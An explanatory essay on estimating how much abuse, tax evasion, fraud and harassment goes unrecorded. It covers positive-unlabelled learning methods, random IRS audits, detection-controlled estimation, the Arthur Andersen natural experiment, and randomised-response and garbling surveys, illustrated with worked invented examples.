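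Kumar and Lambert designed PULSNAR to estimate the hidden share when disclosure varies. They call such cases "selected not at random", though other papers use "selected at random" when disclosure depends on a case's features and "selected completely at random" when disclosure is constant. PULSNAR builds on a simpler method that assumes constant disclosure. In that method, a program scores everyone, and the analyst draws one curve for the scores of recorded positives and another for everyone else's. The second curve mixes hidden positives with true negatives, so it is never lower than the hidden positives' contribution. If hidden and recorded positives have the same pattern of scores, that contribution is a scaled copy of the first curve. The largest copy that fits under the second curve gives an upper limit on the hidden share.

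Suppose a program could perfectly separate the hospital's abused patients from the rest. The charts record 250 childless women and 50 mothers as abused, and they miss another 250 childless women and 450 mothers. The simpler method estimates the hidden cases by finding the largest copy of the recorded cases that fits among them, and that copy must keep the ratio of five childless women to one mother. A copy of 300 cases includes all 250 hidden childless women and cannot grow further, so the method reports about 300 hidden cases when there are 700.

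PULSNAR sorts the recorded positives into clusters with similar features, estimates the hidden cases for each cluster separately, and adds up the results. If it puts mothers and childless women in different clusters, it finds 450 and 250 hidden cases, which add up to the correct total. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) also uses clustering and gives the example of financial transactions in which only confirmed frauds have a label.

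Kumar and Lambert tested PULSNAR on artificial data with five subtypes of positive cases. The subtypes were equally common among the 2,000 recorded cases, but among the hidden cases they occurred in the ratio 1:2:4:8:16. As the true hidden share varied from 1% to 50%, only PULSNAR's estimates stayed close to it throughout. PULSNAR also did best on six public datasets, including frog calls and dried beans, where Kumar and Lambert hid labels unevenly across known categories. In all of these tests, they hid labels according to the kind of subtypes PULSNAR is designed to find, an advantage it may not have on real data.

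The analyst also has to know beforehand whether disclosure varies. PULSNAR's clustering step always finds at least two clusters, so if the recorded cases are all of one kind, the method can count the same hidden people twice. I expect overlap to be the bigger problem for partner violence.

If many women who fell have charts just like those of women whose partners beat them, a larger copy fits under the curve and the estimate is too high. Hidden cases that resemble no recorded case cause the opposite error, and Kumar and Lambert warn that their method may then underestimate the hidden share.

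The most encouraging result on real patients concerns self-harm. Kumar, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *PULSNAR*, applied the method to American veterans' records. Kumar and Lambert report that a chart review confirmed the method's estimate of how much self-harm had no diagnosis code. But a chart reviewer can find only what a doctor noticed and wrote down, so the review would miss any patient whose cover story the doctor believed.

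### Comparing groups without counting cases

A health department may not need to know how many patients are abused. To decide where to send social workers, it may be enough to know which groups suffer more violence. Shanmugam and colleagues designed their method, PURPLE, to answer that question. It splits the recorded risk of a patient with symptoms x in group g into two factors:

P(s = 1 | x, g) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | y = 1, g).

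The first factor depends only on the symptoms and the second only on the group. This split requires three assumptions: nobody has a false diagnosis of violence, every true case within a group is equally likely to enter the record regardless of symptoms, and the same symptoms imply the same risk of violence in every group.

Some invented figures show how the method works.

| | Childless women | Mothers |
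|---|---|---|
| Recorded violence among patients with facial injuries | 10% | 5% |
| Recorded violence among other patients | 2% | 1% |
| Share of patients with facial injuries | 10% | 30% |
| Recorded violence overall | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Among women with the same symptoms, mothers have half the recorded risk of childless women. Under the third assumption, those women have the same true risk, so the gap comes from disclosure, and PURPLE estimates that abused mothers are half as likely to enter the record. It then applies a single set of symptom risks to both groups. Using the childless women's figures, the average risk is 4.4% for mothers (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%) and 2.8% for childless women. Violence is therefore about 1.6 times as common among mothers, even though less of it is recorded in their charts.

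The actual level of violence remains unknown. A recorded risk of 10% for a childless woman with a facial injury could mean a true risk of 10% and full disclosure, or a true risk of 40% and a disclosure rate of 25%. Multiplying every true risk by four and dividing every disclosure rate by four changes neither the recorded figures nor the ratio between the groups, because the factor of four appears in both groups' averages and cancels in the ratio. Shanmugam and colleagues note that no method can recover even this ratio from such records without assumptions. Many rival methods also estimate the level by assuming that some sets of symptoms make the condition certain, an assumption PURPLE does not need.

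Shanmugam and colleagues first tested PURPLE on artificial data for two groups of 10,000 and 20,000 people. Of the five methods they compared, only PURPLE recovered the true ratio both when the features cleanly separated positives from negatives and when they did not. They then used real hospital records but simulated who had a condition, with a probability that rose with the number of suspicious symptoms. In one version, these symptoms were 100 diagnosis codes for injuries to the head, neck and face, which earlier research had linked to partner violence. Some of the other methods gave ratios more than four times the true value, while PURPLE stayed accurate. However, these simulations followed PURPLE's assumptions, so they show only that the method works when those assumptions are true.

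The real data came from two sets of emergency-department records. One covered 293,297 visits by adult women to a Boston hospital. The other was a national sample of 33.1 million visits, about 15.4 million of them by adult women. A visit counted as a recorded case if it had a code such as "battering by an intimate partner". The table gives PURPLE's estimate of how common violence was in each group relative to other patients, with the standard deviation over five random splits of the data.

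| Group | National sample | Boston hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) | 2.44 ± 0.07 | 2.65 ± 0.31 |
| On Medicare (public insurance mainly for people over 65) | 0.37 ± 0.01 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |
| White | 0.82 ± 0.02 | Too uncertain to rank groups reliably |
| Not legally married | No data | 1.48 ± 0.21 |
| In the poorest quarter of postcodes | 1.16 ± 0.02 | No data |
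| In the richest quarter of postcodes | 0.87 ± 0.03 | No data |
| In a central county of a large metropolitan area | 1.18 ± 0.02 | No data |

Most of these results agree with earlier research, and the steady decline with income is more plausible than the raw diagnoses, which show no pattern. The insurance figures need more care because the Boston analysis included only patients on Medicaid or Medicare, so its two figures give the same comparison in opposite directions. Medicare patients are also much older on average, and Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of violence for a given set of symptoms depends on age. The third assumption is therefore doubtful for the largest difference in the table.

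Shanmugam and colleagues excluded men because the assumption might fail for them, and girls under 18 because their injuries might come from child abuse. They also offer two checks. The first compares PURPLE with a model that lets symptoms mean different things in different groups. If the freer model predicts recorded diagnoses better, that suggests a problem with PURPLE's assumptions. The second checks whether PURPLE's predicted diagnosis rates match the recorded ones within each group. PURPLE passed both checks on both datasets.

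Neither check can detect a difference between groups that is the same for all symptoms. In the invented example, mothers might disclose as readily as childless women, but a mother's injury might be half as likely to come from violence because mothers have more accidents while looking after toddlers. The charts would be identical. The true ratio would then be 2.2 to 2.8, or about 0.8, but PURPLE's estimate would still be 1.6.

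Shanmugam and colleagues reply with a proof that PURPLE's ratio is a lower bound when the assumption fails in a way they consider plausible. In this failure, the group with more violence overall also has a higher risk for any given symptoms, by a constant factor. For example, a man and a woman may arrive with the same injuries, but violence is more likely to be the cause of the woman's. PURPLE counts the constant factor as better disclosure, so its ratio of the worse-affected group's violence to the other group's is too low. If a mother's injuries were 1.5 times as likely as a childless woman's to come from violence, the true ratio would be about 2.4, and PURPLE's 1.6 would be a lower bound. The proof also covers the mothers with toddlers, but it is little help there. In that case, childless women are the worse-affected group, with about 1.3 times as much violence as mothers, and PURPLE estimates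 that ratio at about 0.6. The lower bound is valid, but a health department that relied on PURPLE would send its social workers to the wrong group.

The second assumption can also fail. A black eye is more likely than a sprained wrist to make a doctor ask about violence, so black eyes will be overrepresented among recorded cases, and PURPLE will overestimate how strongly they indicate abuse. When Shanmugam and colleagues simulated a link between symptoms and diagnosis, the estimated ratio had small errors that grew as the link became stronger.

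### Testing a correction by hiding known cases

Since nobody knows which unlabelled patients are positive, researchers often test a correction by creating hidden cases of their own. In *Evaluating the Quality of Positive Unlabeled Learning Methods*, Kumar, Schneider and colleagues (2025) remove the labels from some known positives and run the method again. If they hide cases equal to 5% of the dataset, the estimated number of hidden cases should rise by the same amount. They repeat this with different amounts and plot the estimate against the share they removed. An unbiased method should give a straight line with a slope of 1 that meets the vertical axis, where nothing has been removed, at the true hidden share. On artificial data and three public datasets, the plots showed the biases of four estimation methods.

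The approach is still used. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) relabels 25%, 50% or 75% of confirmed animal collisions as ordinary crashes, then compares its estimate of how much was hidden with the known amount. It also retrains its model on the altered labels and checks how many of the relabeled crashes the model still flags as animal collisions.

This kind of test catches faulty algebra or code well, but a method can pass it and still be badly wrong about concealment. The simpler method that PULSNAR builds on estimated about 300 hidden cases at the hospital, where there were 700. If the analyst now hides half of the recorded cases at random, 125 childless women and 25 mothers lose their labels. There are then 375 hidden childless women and 125 recorded ones, a ratio of three to one. The method applies that ratio to all 150 remaining recorded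 cases and reports 450 hidden cases. The estimate has risen by exactly the 150 cases that the analyst hid, so the slope is 1, but the line still gives an original total of 300, less than half the true number.

The test misses the error because the hidden half is a random sample of women already on record, so it has the same ratio of five childless women to every mother. Among the patients who really were hidden, mothers outnumber childless women. An analyst could hide more mothers than childless women, much as Kumar and Lambert hid more of some subtypes than others, but would have to guess the right ratio.

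Published comparisons can overstate performance for a related reason. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) points out that many developers tune their methods on data that include confirmed negatives, which a real user would not have. A hospital, for example, cannot rule out abuse just because a patient denies it.

Experiments that hide known cases also cannot represent people who never disclose. Every label an analyst can remove belongs to a woman who told someone or was identified by her injuries. Women who tell no one may come to the hospital less often, or only with complaints that raise no suspicion. If so, no recorded case resembles them, and the experiment cannot show how many of them a correction misses.

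## The case for investigating a random sample

Correcting a hospital's charts with a formula requires an assumption about the women who tell nobody. Tax authorities, and many economists who study tax evasion, prefer to pay investigators to establish the truth for a small number of people. They choose those people at random, so people with clean records can be investigated too. Ideally this produces a gold-standard sample, a set of cases whose true labels don't depend on the subject's willingness to tell. An analyst can use the sample to estimate prevalence, test a model, or correct a much larger set of recorded labels before training on them.

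### What a few hundred investigations can settle

Suppose an investigator could learn the truth about 500 patients picked at random from the invented hospital, where 1,000 of the 10,000 patients have a violent partner and 300 have the violence on their charts. She would find about 50 abused women, or 10%. The margin of error for a share p in a sample of n people is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

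which comes to 2.6 percentage points here. The 3% on the charts is far outside that range. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the hospital, so a hospital with a million patients would need no more investigations than this one.

The same sample of 500 patients can be used to test a model. The detector that flags only women who disclosed would flag about 15 of the 50 abused women in the sample. Its recall would be 30%, rather than the 100% it scored on the charts. The margin of error is 13 points because only the 50 abused women count towards recall, but that is precise enough to reject the detector.

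The sample also supplies the disclosure rates that a correction needs. About 25 of the 50 abused women would be mothers, and two or three of those would have the violence recorded on their charts. If two do, the hospital will estimate a disclosure rate of 8% and count each recorded mother as 12.5 true cases. If three do, it will count each as about 8. A difference of one chart therefore changes the estimated number of abused mothers from 625 to 417, when the true number is 500.

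A random sample must be much larger when the fact being investigated is rare. Finding 50 true cases takes about 500 investigations if one person in ten is affected, but about 50,000 if one in a thousand is. Investigating mainly the people a model flags only partly reduces this number, because estimating how many cases the model missed still requires a large sample of the people it did not flag. Suppose a model flags 100 people out of 100,000, and that 50 of them are true cases, as are 50 of the people it did not flag. Its recall is 50%. An investigator who checks all 100 flagged people and a random 1,000 of the others will most likely find no missed cases and estimate the recall at 100%. If she finds one, it represents about 100 missed cases, and her estimate drops to 33%.

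### Random audits of American taxpayers

Investigating a random sample works unusually well for tax because under-reporting is common. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) estimates from random audits that about 60% of Americans with income from a solely owned business under-report that income. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, can also compel people to produce their records, which a hospital cannot do.

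The IRS used to audit every return in its random samples thoroughly, which heavily burdened the taxpayers it picked. Feinstein (2004), in *Statistical Analysis of Compliance Using the NRP Data*, explains how the National Research Program, which replaced the earlier programme, tried to lighten that burden. Staff first compare each return with other information to decide what needs checking. They accept some returns without contacting the taxpayer, settle simple questions by letter, and audit the rest more fully. To learn what these shortcuts miss, the new programme included a calibration sample of roughly 1,100 taxpayers, all of whom were to be audited.

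According to the IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016*, the programme began with about 45,000 returns for 2001 and switched to about 14,000 a year starting with 2006. The IRS samples high earners at a higher rate than other taxpayers so that it has enough of them to study, then gives each of them less weight in the totals to keep the estimates representative.

Tax authorities also use the results of random audits to choose whom to audit routinely. The random sample includes people who do not look suspicious, so it can weaken the feedback loop created when a model learns only from cases that investigators chose to check.

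The IRS is now piloting AI to choose the random sample itself, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Drawing more of the sample from returns that a model rates as risky can make the sample more efficient, as long as every return keeps a known chance of selection. But a model trained on past audits will not detect the kinds of evasion that past auditors missed, so returns that contain them may become rarer in the sample.

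Staff time is the other constraint. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025* reports that the IRS lost about 36% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal year 2024 and January 2026. An examiner who spends a week on a randomly chosen honest taxpayer has a week less for a suspicious one, which is harder to justify with fewer examiners.

### Estimating what the auditors missed

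An audit establishes the truth only if the auditor finds everything. In a 1976 random-audit study, IRS auditors worked without the forms that employers, banks and other payers send to the agency. The IRS later compared those forms with the auditors' findings. The auditors had found only about 30% of the unreported income shown on the forms, missing $2.28 for every dollar they found.

After that, the IRS assumed that for every dollar of income auditors detected without such forms, they missed up to $2.28, so it multiplied the amount detected by up to 3.28. This factor comes from a detection rate measured on income that someone had reported to the IRS, but it is applied to income that perhaps no one had reported. Cash from a customer is probably harder to trace than interest from a bank, and if so, even 3.28 would be too low.

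Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, found a way to estimate the missing share from the audits alone. The method, called detection-controlled estimation, uses two equations. One predicts how much a taxpayer evades from features such as income, tax rate and whether the taxpayer runs a business or a farm. The other predicts what fraction of that evasion the examiner finds, from the complexity of the return, the examiner's grade and the examiner's own average performance. The audit file contains only the product:

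evasion found = evasion committed × fraction detected.

Feinstein's program searches for the values in both equations that make the recorded audit results most probable.

Differences between examiners help to separate how much taxpayers evade from how much examiners detect. Suppose two examiners receive similar returns, and one finds $300 of evasion per return while the other finds $600. The first examiner must be detecting half as much as the second. This reasoning fails if managers give the worst-looking returns to their best examiners, since the higher figure would then partly reflect greater evasion.

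Feinstein applied the method to random audits of 1982 and 1985 returns, estimating a separate effect for each of the 43 examiners in each year who had handled at least 15 cases. Examiners varied widely in the share of evasion they detected, which averaged about half. The resulting multiplier was just under 2, and the estimate of total unpaid tax for 1987 was $83.7 billion, close to the IRS's own estimate of $84.9 billion. Such different methods could agree because many of the IRS's multipliers were well below 3.28.

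The agreement is encouraging, but Feinstein warned that the absolute level of evasion is much less certain than the comparison between examiners. If the better examiner in the example finds everything, true evasion is $600 per return. If she finds half, it is $1,200, and her colleague finds a quarter. The audit file would look the same in both cases. Feinstein's model reaches a single answer by assuming a mathematical form for the two equations. Oddly, it implied that examiners find inflated deductions less often than hidden income, although deductions leave a paper trail. Feinstein suggested having a group of outstanding examiners investigate a set of reference cases to help establish the level.

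For 2014 to 2016, the correction raised the IRS's estimate of tax lost each year to under-reporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion, so almost half of the estimate is tax that no auditor found. GAO criticised the IRS for not analysing why so much goes undetected, and the IRS said in 2025 that it was developing a new method for its next estimate, due in summer 2026. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026) reported in November that the new estimate had still not appeared.

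These figures also include honest mistakes, because it is easier for an auditor to show that income is missing than to prove that someone meant to hide it. In *Tax Fraud* (2026), GAO tried to separate out fraud, partly by simulating what went undetected, and estimated it at between $116 billion and $304 billion a year.

### Evasion that no examiner finds

The IRS bases its official estimates of how much income goes unreported on the assumption that its best examiners find everything. Guyton and colleagues show that this assumption is badly wrong for the richest taxpayers. They pooled random audits of 105,167 taxpayers for 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people in most of the income distribution had failed to report 4% to 5% of their true income, compared with 0.6% for the top 0.01%.

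The random audits implied that the top 0.01% evaded less than 0.05% of its tax. Either the very rich are exceptionally honest or the auditors missed what they were hiding. Ordinary audits, which target suspicious returns, found that the same group owed an extra $967 million a year. That amounts to evading at least 1.2% of its tax, even if everyone in the group whom the IRS did not audit had paid in full.

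Much of the missing income was in foreign accounts. From 2009, the IRS let people declare hidden accounts and avoid prosecution. In earlier random audits, auditors had checked 98 of the people who came forward and had flagged fewer than five for undeclared accounts. The sample is small, and it leaves out anyone who stopped evading because an auditor caught them. But nearly 7% of the top 0.01% appeared on Guyton and colleagues' lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than the random audits suggested.

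Auditors also missed income inside private businesses whose profits are taxed on their owners' personal returns. They usually checked whether the owner had copied the business's figures correctly, but didn't check the business itself. In a separate random audit of 4,515 such companies, auditors found that about a fifth of net income was unreported. At the very top of the income distribution, close to half of reported income comes through such businesses.

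Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern by the cost of concealment. A shell company costs about the same to set up however much income it hides, so it is worthwhile only for people with a lot to hide. Frequent audits of the rich can even encourage them to buy better concealment, if auditors can't detect what it hides.

Comparing examiners cannot reveal this income, because even the best examiners miss it. Guyton and colleagues therefore added it separately, using the audits of private businesses and outside estimates of offshore wealth. The table gives their main estimates for the top 1%.

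| What the estimate includes | Share of true income unreported by the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Only what random auditors found | 2.3% |
| Also what detection-controlled estimation adds | 12.4% |
| Also offshore accounts and private businesses | 17.1% (14.1% to 21.8% under other assumptions) |

The comparable figure for the bottom 90% is about 10%. The first version of the paper, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues' *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2021), put unreported income at 21% for the top 1% and about 7% for the bottom half. Both versions use the same 105,167 individual audits, so the figures differ because the researchers changed how they estimated and allocated the income that the auditors missed.

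That allocation is still the weakest step. Detection-controlled estimation gives a total for undetected income but little information about who earned it, and changing the assumption about who earned it moves the estimated evasion rate for the top 0.1% by about 10 percentage points. The finding that random audits understated evasion by the rich is much better supported than any particular estimate of the rate.

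Guyton and colleagues stress that these are limits of the audits the IRS conducted in those years, and that better procedures might overcome them. For a very rich taxpayer, that would mean sending specialists who can trace ownership through several companies. Auditing more rich people with the same procedures would reduce the random error in the estimate without correcting its bias.

### A natural experiment on corporate fraud

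Sometimes an accident causes a group to be investigated thoroughly for reasons unrelated to its members' conduct. In late 2001, the American energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal that also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen. They all came under suspicion and had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. Journalists and investors were also looking for similar scandals.

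Economists used this to estimate how much corporate fraud normally stays hidden. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, and counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Since the companies could not have foreseen the scrutiny, it cannot have deterred those frauds. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and if the scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients, then

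share of frauds normally caught = rate caught at other companies / rate caught at former Andersen clients.

Suppose 10% of the companies in each group were committing fraud. If investigators caught every fraud at Andersen's former clients but found fraud at only 3% of other companies, the normal detection rate would be 30%.

The estimated detection rate was 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, 34% for serious corrections to published accounts, 47% for fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits and 52% for cases that led to action by the financial regulator. The economists trusted the first two figures most, because new auditors were best placed to find that kind of misconduct. Combining them gave 33%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that share by 0.33 gives an estimated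 true share of about 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

The economists call the hidden share a lower bound because the scrutiny of Andersen's former clients probably missed some frauds. If it exposed only 80% of them, the normal detection rate would be 26% (0.8 × 33%), and about 13% of companies would be committing fraud. Investigators also became more alert at other companies after Enron, which narrowed the gap between them and Andersen's former clients and made the normal detection rate look higher than it was.

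The bound fails if Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies, since a higher rate of exposure would then partly reflect more fraud. The economists found no sign of this in the years before the scandal, either in the number of frauds caught or in two scores that predict manipulation from a company's accounts. The number caught is weak evidence, because a lax auditor could have more dishonest clients and catch fewer of them. The scores are better evidence, as are the two groups' similar rates of exposed fraud from 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded.

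The 10% estimate also depends on applying the 33% rate, which was measured on accounting problems, to the broader set of frauds alleged in lawsuits. Using the 47% rate measured for the lawsuits themselves would lower the estimate to about 7%. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because companies nearly always settle these cases before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

### When the subjects may be victims

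A random audit takes some of an honest taxpayer's time and may worry them, but investigating a possible abuse victim could put her in danger. A hospital would have to question her relatives or her partner to learn the truth whether or not she wanted to tell it, and a violent partner might punish her for the questions. If staff had a legal duty to report what they found, the research could also set off the custody dispute she had stayed silent to avoid. Most patients in the sample would not be victims, but strangers would still look into their marriages.

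A hospital can instead invite a random sample of patients to a private, voluntary interview, away from anyone who came with them and with help available if they want it. But patients can refuse or lie, so the hospital loses the main advantage of an audit. Suppose it invites 500 women, 300 agree, and 30 report violence. Even if all 300 answer truthfully, the rate among the 500 could be from 6%, if none of the women who refused is abused, to 46%, if all of them are.

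Legal powers do not fully solve this problem. When taxpayers ignore an audit of a tax credit for low earners, examiners usually disallow the whole credit. The IRS accepts that result when it estimates unpaid tax, but when it estimates improper payments, it assumes these people were about as compliant as similar taxpayers who replied.

Hospitals could also use Feinstein's comparison between examiners. If patients see whichever nurse is on duty, each nurse's patients should be about equally likely to have a violent partner. Suppose one nurse records violence in 2% of her patients and another in 6%, over enough patients to rule out luck. If neither records it falsely, at least 6% of patients are abused, and the first nurse identifies at most a third of them. The hospital can learn this without investigating any patient, and can then find out what the second nurse does differently. The true rate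 may be higher than 6%, because the comparison misses women who would not tell either nurse.

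## The case for making it safe to tell

If one nurse's patients disclose violence three times as often as another's, they may simply feel safer telling her. Some survey statisticians and economists think labels are missing mainly because telling is dangerous, so researchers should reduce the danger before they collect any data. The IRS did this when it let people declare hidden foreign accounts without facing prosecution. Few institutions can remove the consequences of disclosure that way. A hospital has no power over custody courts, and a company can't watch every supervisor. But both can collect answers so that no one who sees a record can tell what the person said.

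### Randomised response

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed using a spinner to make it safer to answer truthfully. The spinner points to statement A with probability p and otherwise to statement B. In a hospital, A could be "my partner is violent" and B "my partner is not violent". The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether the statement it points to is true. A "yes" may come from an abused woman whose spinner landed on A, or from a woman with a peaceful partner whose spinner landed on B.

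The interviewer learns little about any one woman, but the total is still informative. If everyone follows the instructions,

share of "yes" answers = prevalence × p + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − p),

which rearranges to

prevalence = (share of "yes" answers + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

In the invented hospital, 10% of women have a violent partner. If p is 75%, 7.5% of the women are abused and say "yes", and 22.5% are not abused and say "yes". In total, 30% say "yes", and the formula gives (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5, or 10%. Only 25% of the women who say "yes" are abused, so a woman's "yes" would prove little to a husband who got hold of it.

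This protection makes the estimate less precise. Warner calculated that if half the population has the trait and p is 75%, a survey needs about 400 respondents to match 100 honest answers to a direct question. At the hospital's rate of 10%, it needs about nine times as many respondents as a direct question answered honestly. Moving p closer to 50% protects people better but makes each answer less informative, and at 50% the answers contain no information.

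Direct answers may not be honest, though. Warner worked through a survey of 1,000 people in which 60% belong to a group and a tenth of those members deny it. With p at 70%, randomised response has 40% of the direct question's mean squared error, which combines random error and bias. With p at 60%, its mean squared error is 62% larger than the direct question's, because the added noise outweighs the bias it removes. These comparisons assume that everyone tells the truth when they use the spinner.

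A frightened respondent may not follow instructions that are meant to protect them. In a common variant of randomized response, people toss a coin in private, say "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Someone who fears that any "yes" will cause trouble can say "no" whatever the coin shows. If many people do this, most of the remaining "yes" answers come from people who mean them, so the coin no longer protects those people. The researcher also can't estimate the true rate, because they no longer know how many "yes" answers the coin produced. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Chuang and colleagues in which many respondents ignored such instructions and gave the safest answer.

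### Hard garbling

Boudreau and colleagues prefer what they call hard garbling, in which the system adds the noise. The respondent answers an ordinary question, and the system records every "yes" and a random share q of the "no" answers as "yes". Respondents cannot prevent this, so even if they all say "no", the system still records some of their answers as "yes".

If r is the recorded "yes" rate and everyone answers truthfully, then

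r = prevalence + (1 − prevalence) × q,

and therefore

prevalence = (r − q) / (1 − q).

Suppose the hospital questions 1,000 women and sets q at 20%. The 100 abused women say "yes", and the system changes 180 of the other 900 answers to "yes". The record then contains 280 "yes" answers, or 28%, and the formula gives (0.28 − 0.20)/0.80, or 10%. The chance that a recorded "yes" is real is 100 in 280, or 36%.

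The margin of error is the usual one for r, divided by 1 − q:

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n) / (1 − q).

Here it is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if all the women had answered a direct question honestly. To reach 1.9 points, the hospital would need 3.5 times as many women. If only 1% of women were abused, it would need about 26 times as many, because almost every recorded "yes" would be noise.

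Most of the extra error comes from chance variation in how many answers the system changes. Boudreau and colleagues reduce it by blocking, which means fixing that number in advance. For example, the system might pick two of every ten respondents before the interviews and record "yes" for both, whatever they say. In the hospital, this cuts the margin of error to 2.1 points, so the survey needs only about 25% more women than a direct one. But blocking also weakens the protection. Someone who obtains ten records with three "yes" answers, and knows that two were automatic, can work out that at least one of those ten women said "yes".

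Hard garbling also requires respondents to trust the people running the survey, since respondents cannot see what the system does with their answers. In randomised response, they control the noise themselves with a spinner or coin. Boudreau and colleagues therefore think randomised response may be better for a single large survey by an unfamiliar organisation. They favour hard garbling for repeated surveys within a company, citing preliminary laboratory evidence from Chassang and Zehnder that its effect lasts while the effect of randomised response fades.

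### Why acting on every complaint silences witnesses

Deniability matters most when someone acts on the answers. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, analyse this as a game between a principal, an agent who may be offending, and a monitor who knows whether the agent is. In a company, these could be head office, a supervisor and a worker on the supervisor's team.

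1. Head office announces how often it will investigate a supervisor after a complaint, and how often without one.
2. The supervisor decides whether to offend. He also threatens to harm the worker if head office investigates him.
3. The worker sees whether he offended and decides whether to complain.
4. Head office investigates at the announced rates. The supervisor can see whether it is investigating him, but not whether the worker complained. If it is, he carries out his threat.

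In one of their numerical examples, the supervisor gains 5 from offending and loses 10 if head office investigates. The worker gains 4 from an investigation she asked for and 1 from one she didn't ask for. Each unit of harm the supervisor does to her lowers his payoff by 20.

Suppose head office investigates every complaint and nothing else. The supervisor threatens the worker with a harm of 5 if she complains. Complaining would gain her only 4, so she stays silent. Head office never investigates, the supervisor keeps his gain of 5 without having to carry out the threat, and the company's records show no complaints. The policy fails because the supervisor can tell from an investigation exactly whom to punish.

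With these numbers, the best policy is to investigate half of all complaints and about 5.2% of supervisors without a complaint. To silence the worker, the supervisor must now threaten a harm of about 4.3. He still has a 5.2% chance of being investigated, and if he is, he loses 10 plus about 87 for the retaliation. His average loss is about 5, which cancels his gain. If he lets her complain, he has a one in two chance of losing 10, so his average loss is again 5. He gains nothing either way, and the model assumes that a supervisor with nothing to gain behaves.

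Head office can ignore half of the complaints and still protect the worker, because that protection depends on the ratio between the rates of investigation with and without a complaint, here just under 10 to 1. To investigate every complaint and keep this ratio, it would also have to investigate about 10% of the supervisors nobody complained about, which would burden innocent people. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recognise that a government that ignores complaints could look complicit, and they suggest that it may prefer to accept the extra investigations.

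Random audits can therefore protect informants as well as measure what is hidden. Before 2004, the British regulator that checks listed companies' accounts investigated only when it received a credible complaint, and it received about 4 a year. It then began examining some companies regardless of complaints, and from 2005 to 2011 it received about 50 credible complaints a year. A company's auditor is well placed to complain but risks losing the client. Routine examinations let the auditor tell the client that an investigation may not have come from a complaint. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this a suggestive anecdote, since other explanations are possible.

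The same protection can help a worker who wants to damage an honest supervisor. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that if such workers may exist, any complaint rate under a single policy is compatible with any rate of offending, from zero to 100 percent.

Comparing two policies is more informative, as long as the ratio stays the same. If head office doubles both rates, the worker's payoffs from complaining and from staying silent both double, so her choice does not change unless the supervisor's conduct does. Suppose head office raises its rates from 20% and 2% to 40% and 4%, and the share of teams with a complaint falls from 30% to 18%. If everyone has understood the new policy and adjusted to it, at least 12% of supervisors must have stopped offending.

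Their practical rule is for head office to lower the ratio until witnesses are willing to talk, then scale up enforcement by raising both rates together until complaints fall. A rise in complaints during the first stage is a good sign. The rule has limits, because in another model heavy punishment makes accusations uninformative.

### The experiment with Bangladeshi garment workers

Boudreau and colleagues tried the first stage at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers. In an earlier survey of garment workers in their communities, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1% said they had experienced it.

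Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from two factories outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. About half the workers, chosen at random, answered direct questions. For the others, the system used hard garbling with q at 20%, and the interviewer explained how it worked. The researchers also randomly varied whether interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies to build rapport, and whether they asked for the worker's team and supervisor. The analysis excludes 102 workers, mainly because one interviewer had not followed the procedure for entering answers, which leaves 2,143.

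When workers were asked directly and neither of the other changes was made, 9.9% reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. Garbling raised these reporting rates by 45%, 290% and 271%, or by 4.4 to 4.8 percentage points each. Neither rapport-building nor leaving out the team and supervisor produced a statistically significant increase at the 5% level.

The next table combines all workers who received each kind of question. Its first column shows those who told the interviewer directly about harassment and said they had also reported it inside the company.

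| | Reported inside the company | Told the interviewer directly | Said "yes" under garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

If the garbled estimates are right, the company had heard from about a quarter of the workers who experienced threats or sexual harassment and about a sixth of those who experienced physical harassment.

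Because many workers had named their teams, Boudreau and colleagues could also estimate how harassment was spread across the factories. In 72% of teams, at least one surveyed worker had been threatened. In 40%, at least one had been sexually harassed, and in 25%, at least one had been physically harassed. Few of these teams had a second surveyed victim of the same kind of harassment (17%, 8% and 14% respectively). The researchers concluded that victims are often isolated, so a company that waits for a second complaint before acting would miss most cases. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, they advised the company that firing every offending manager would be very costly and that changing managers' behaviour might cost less.

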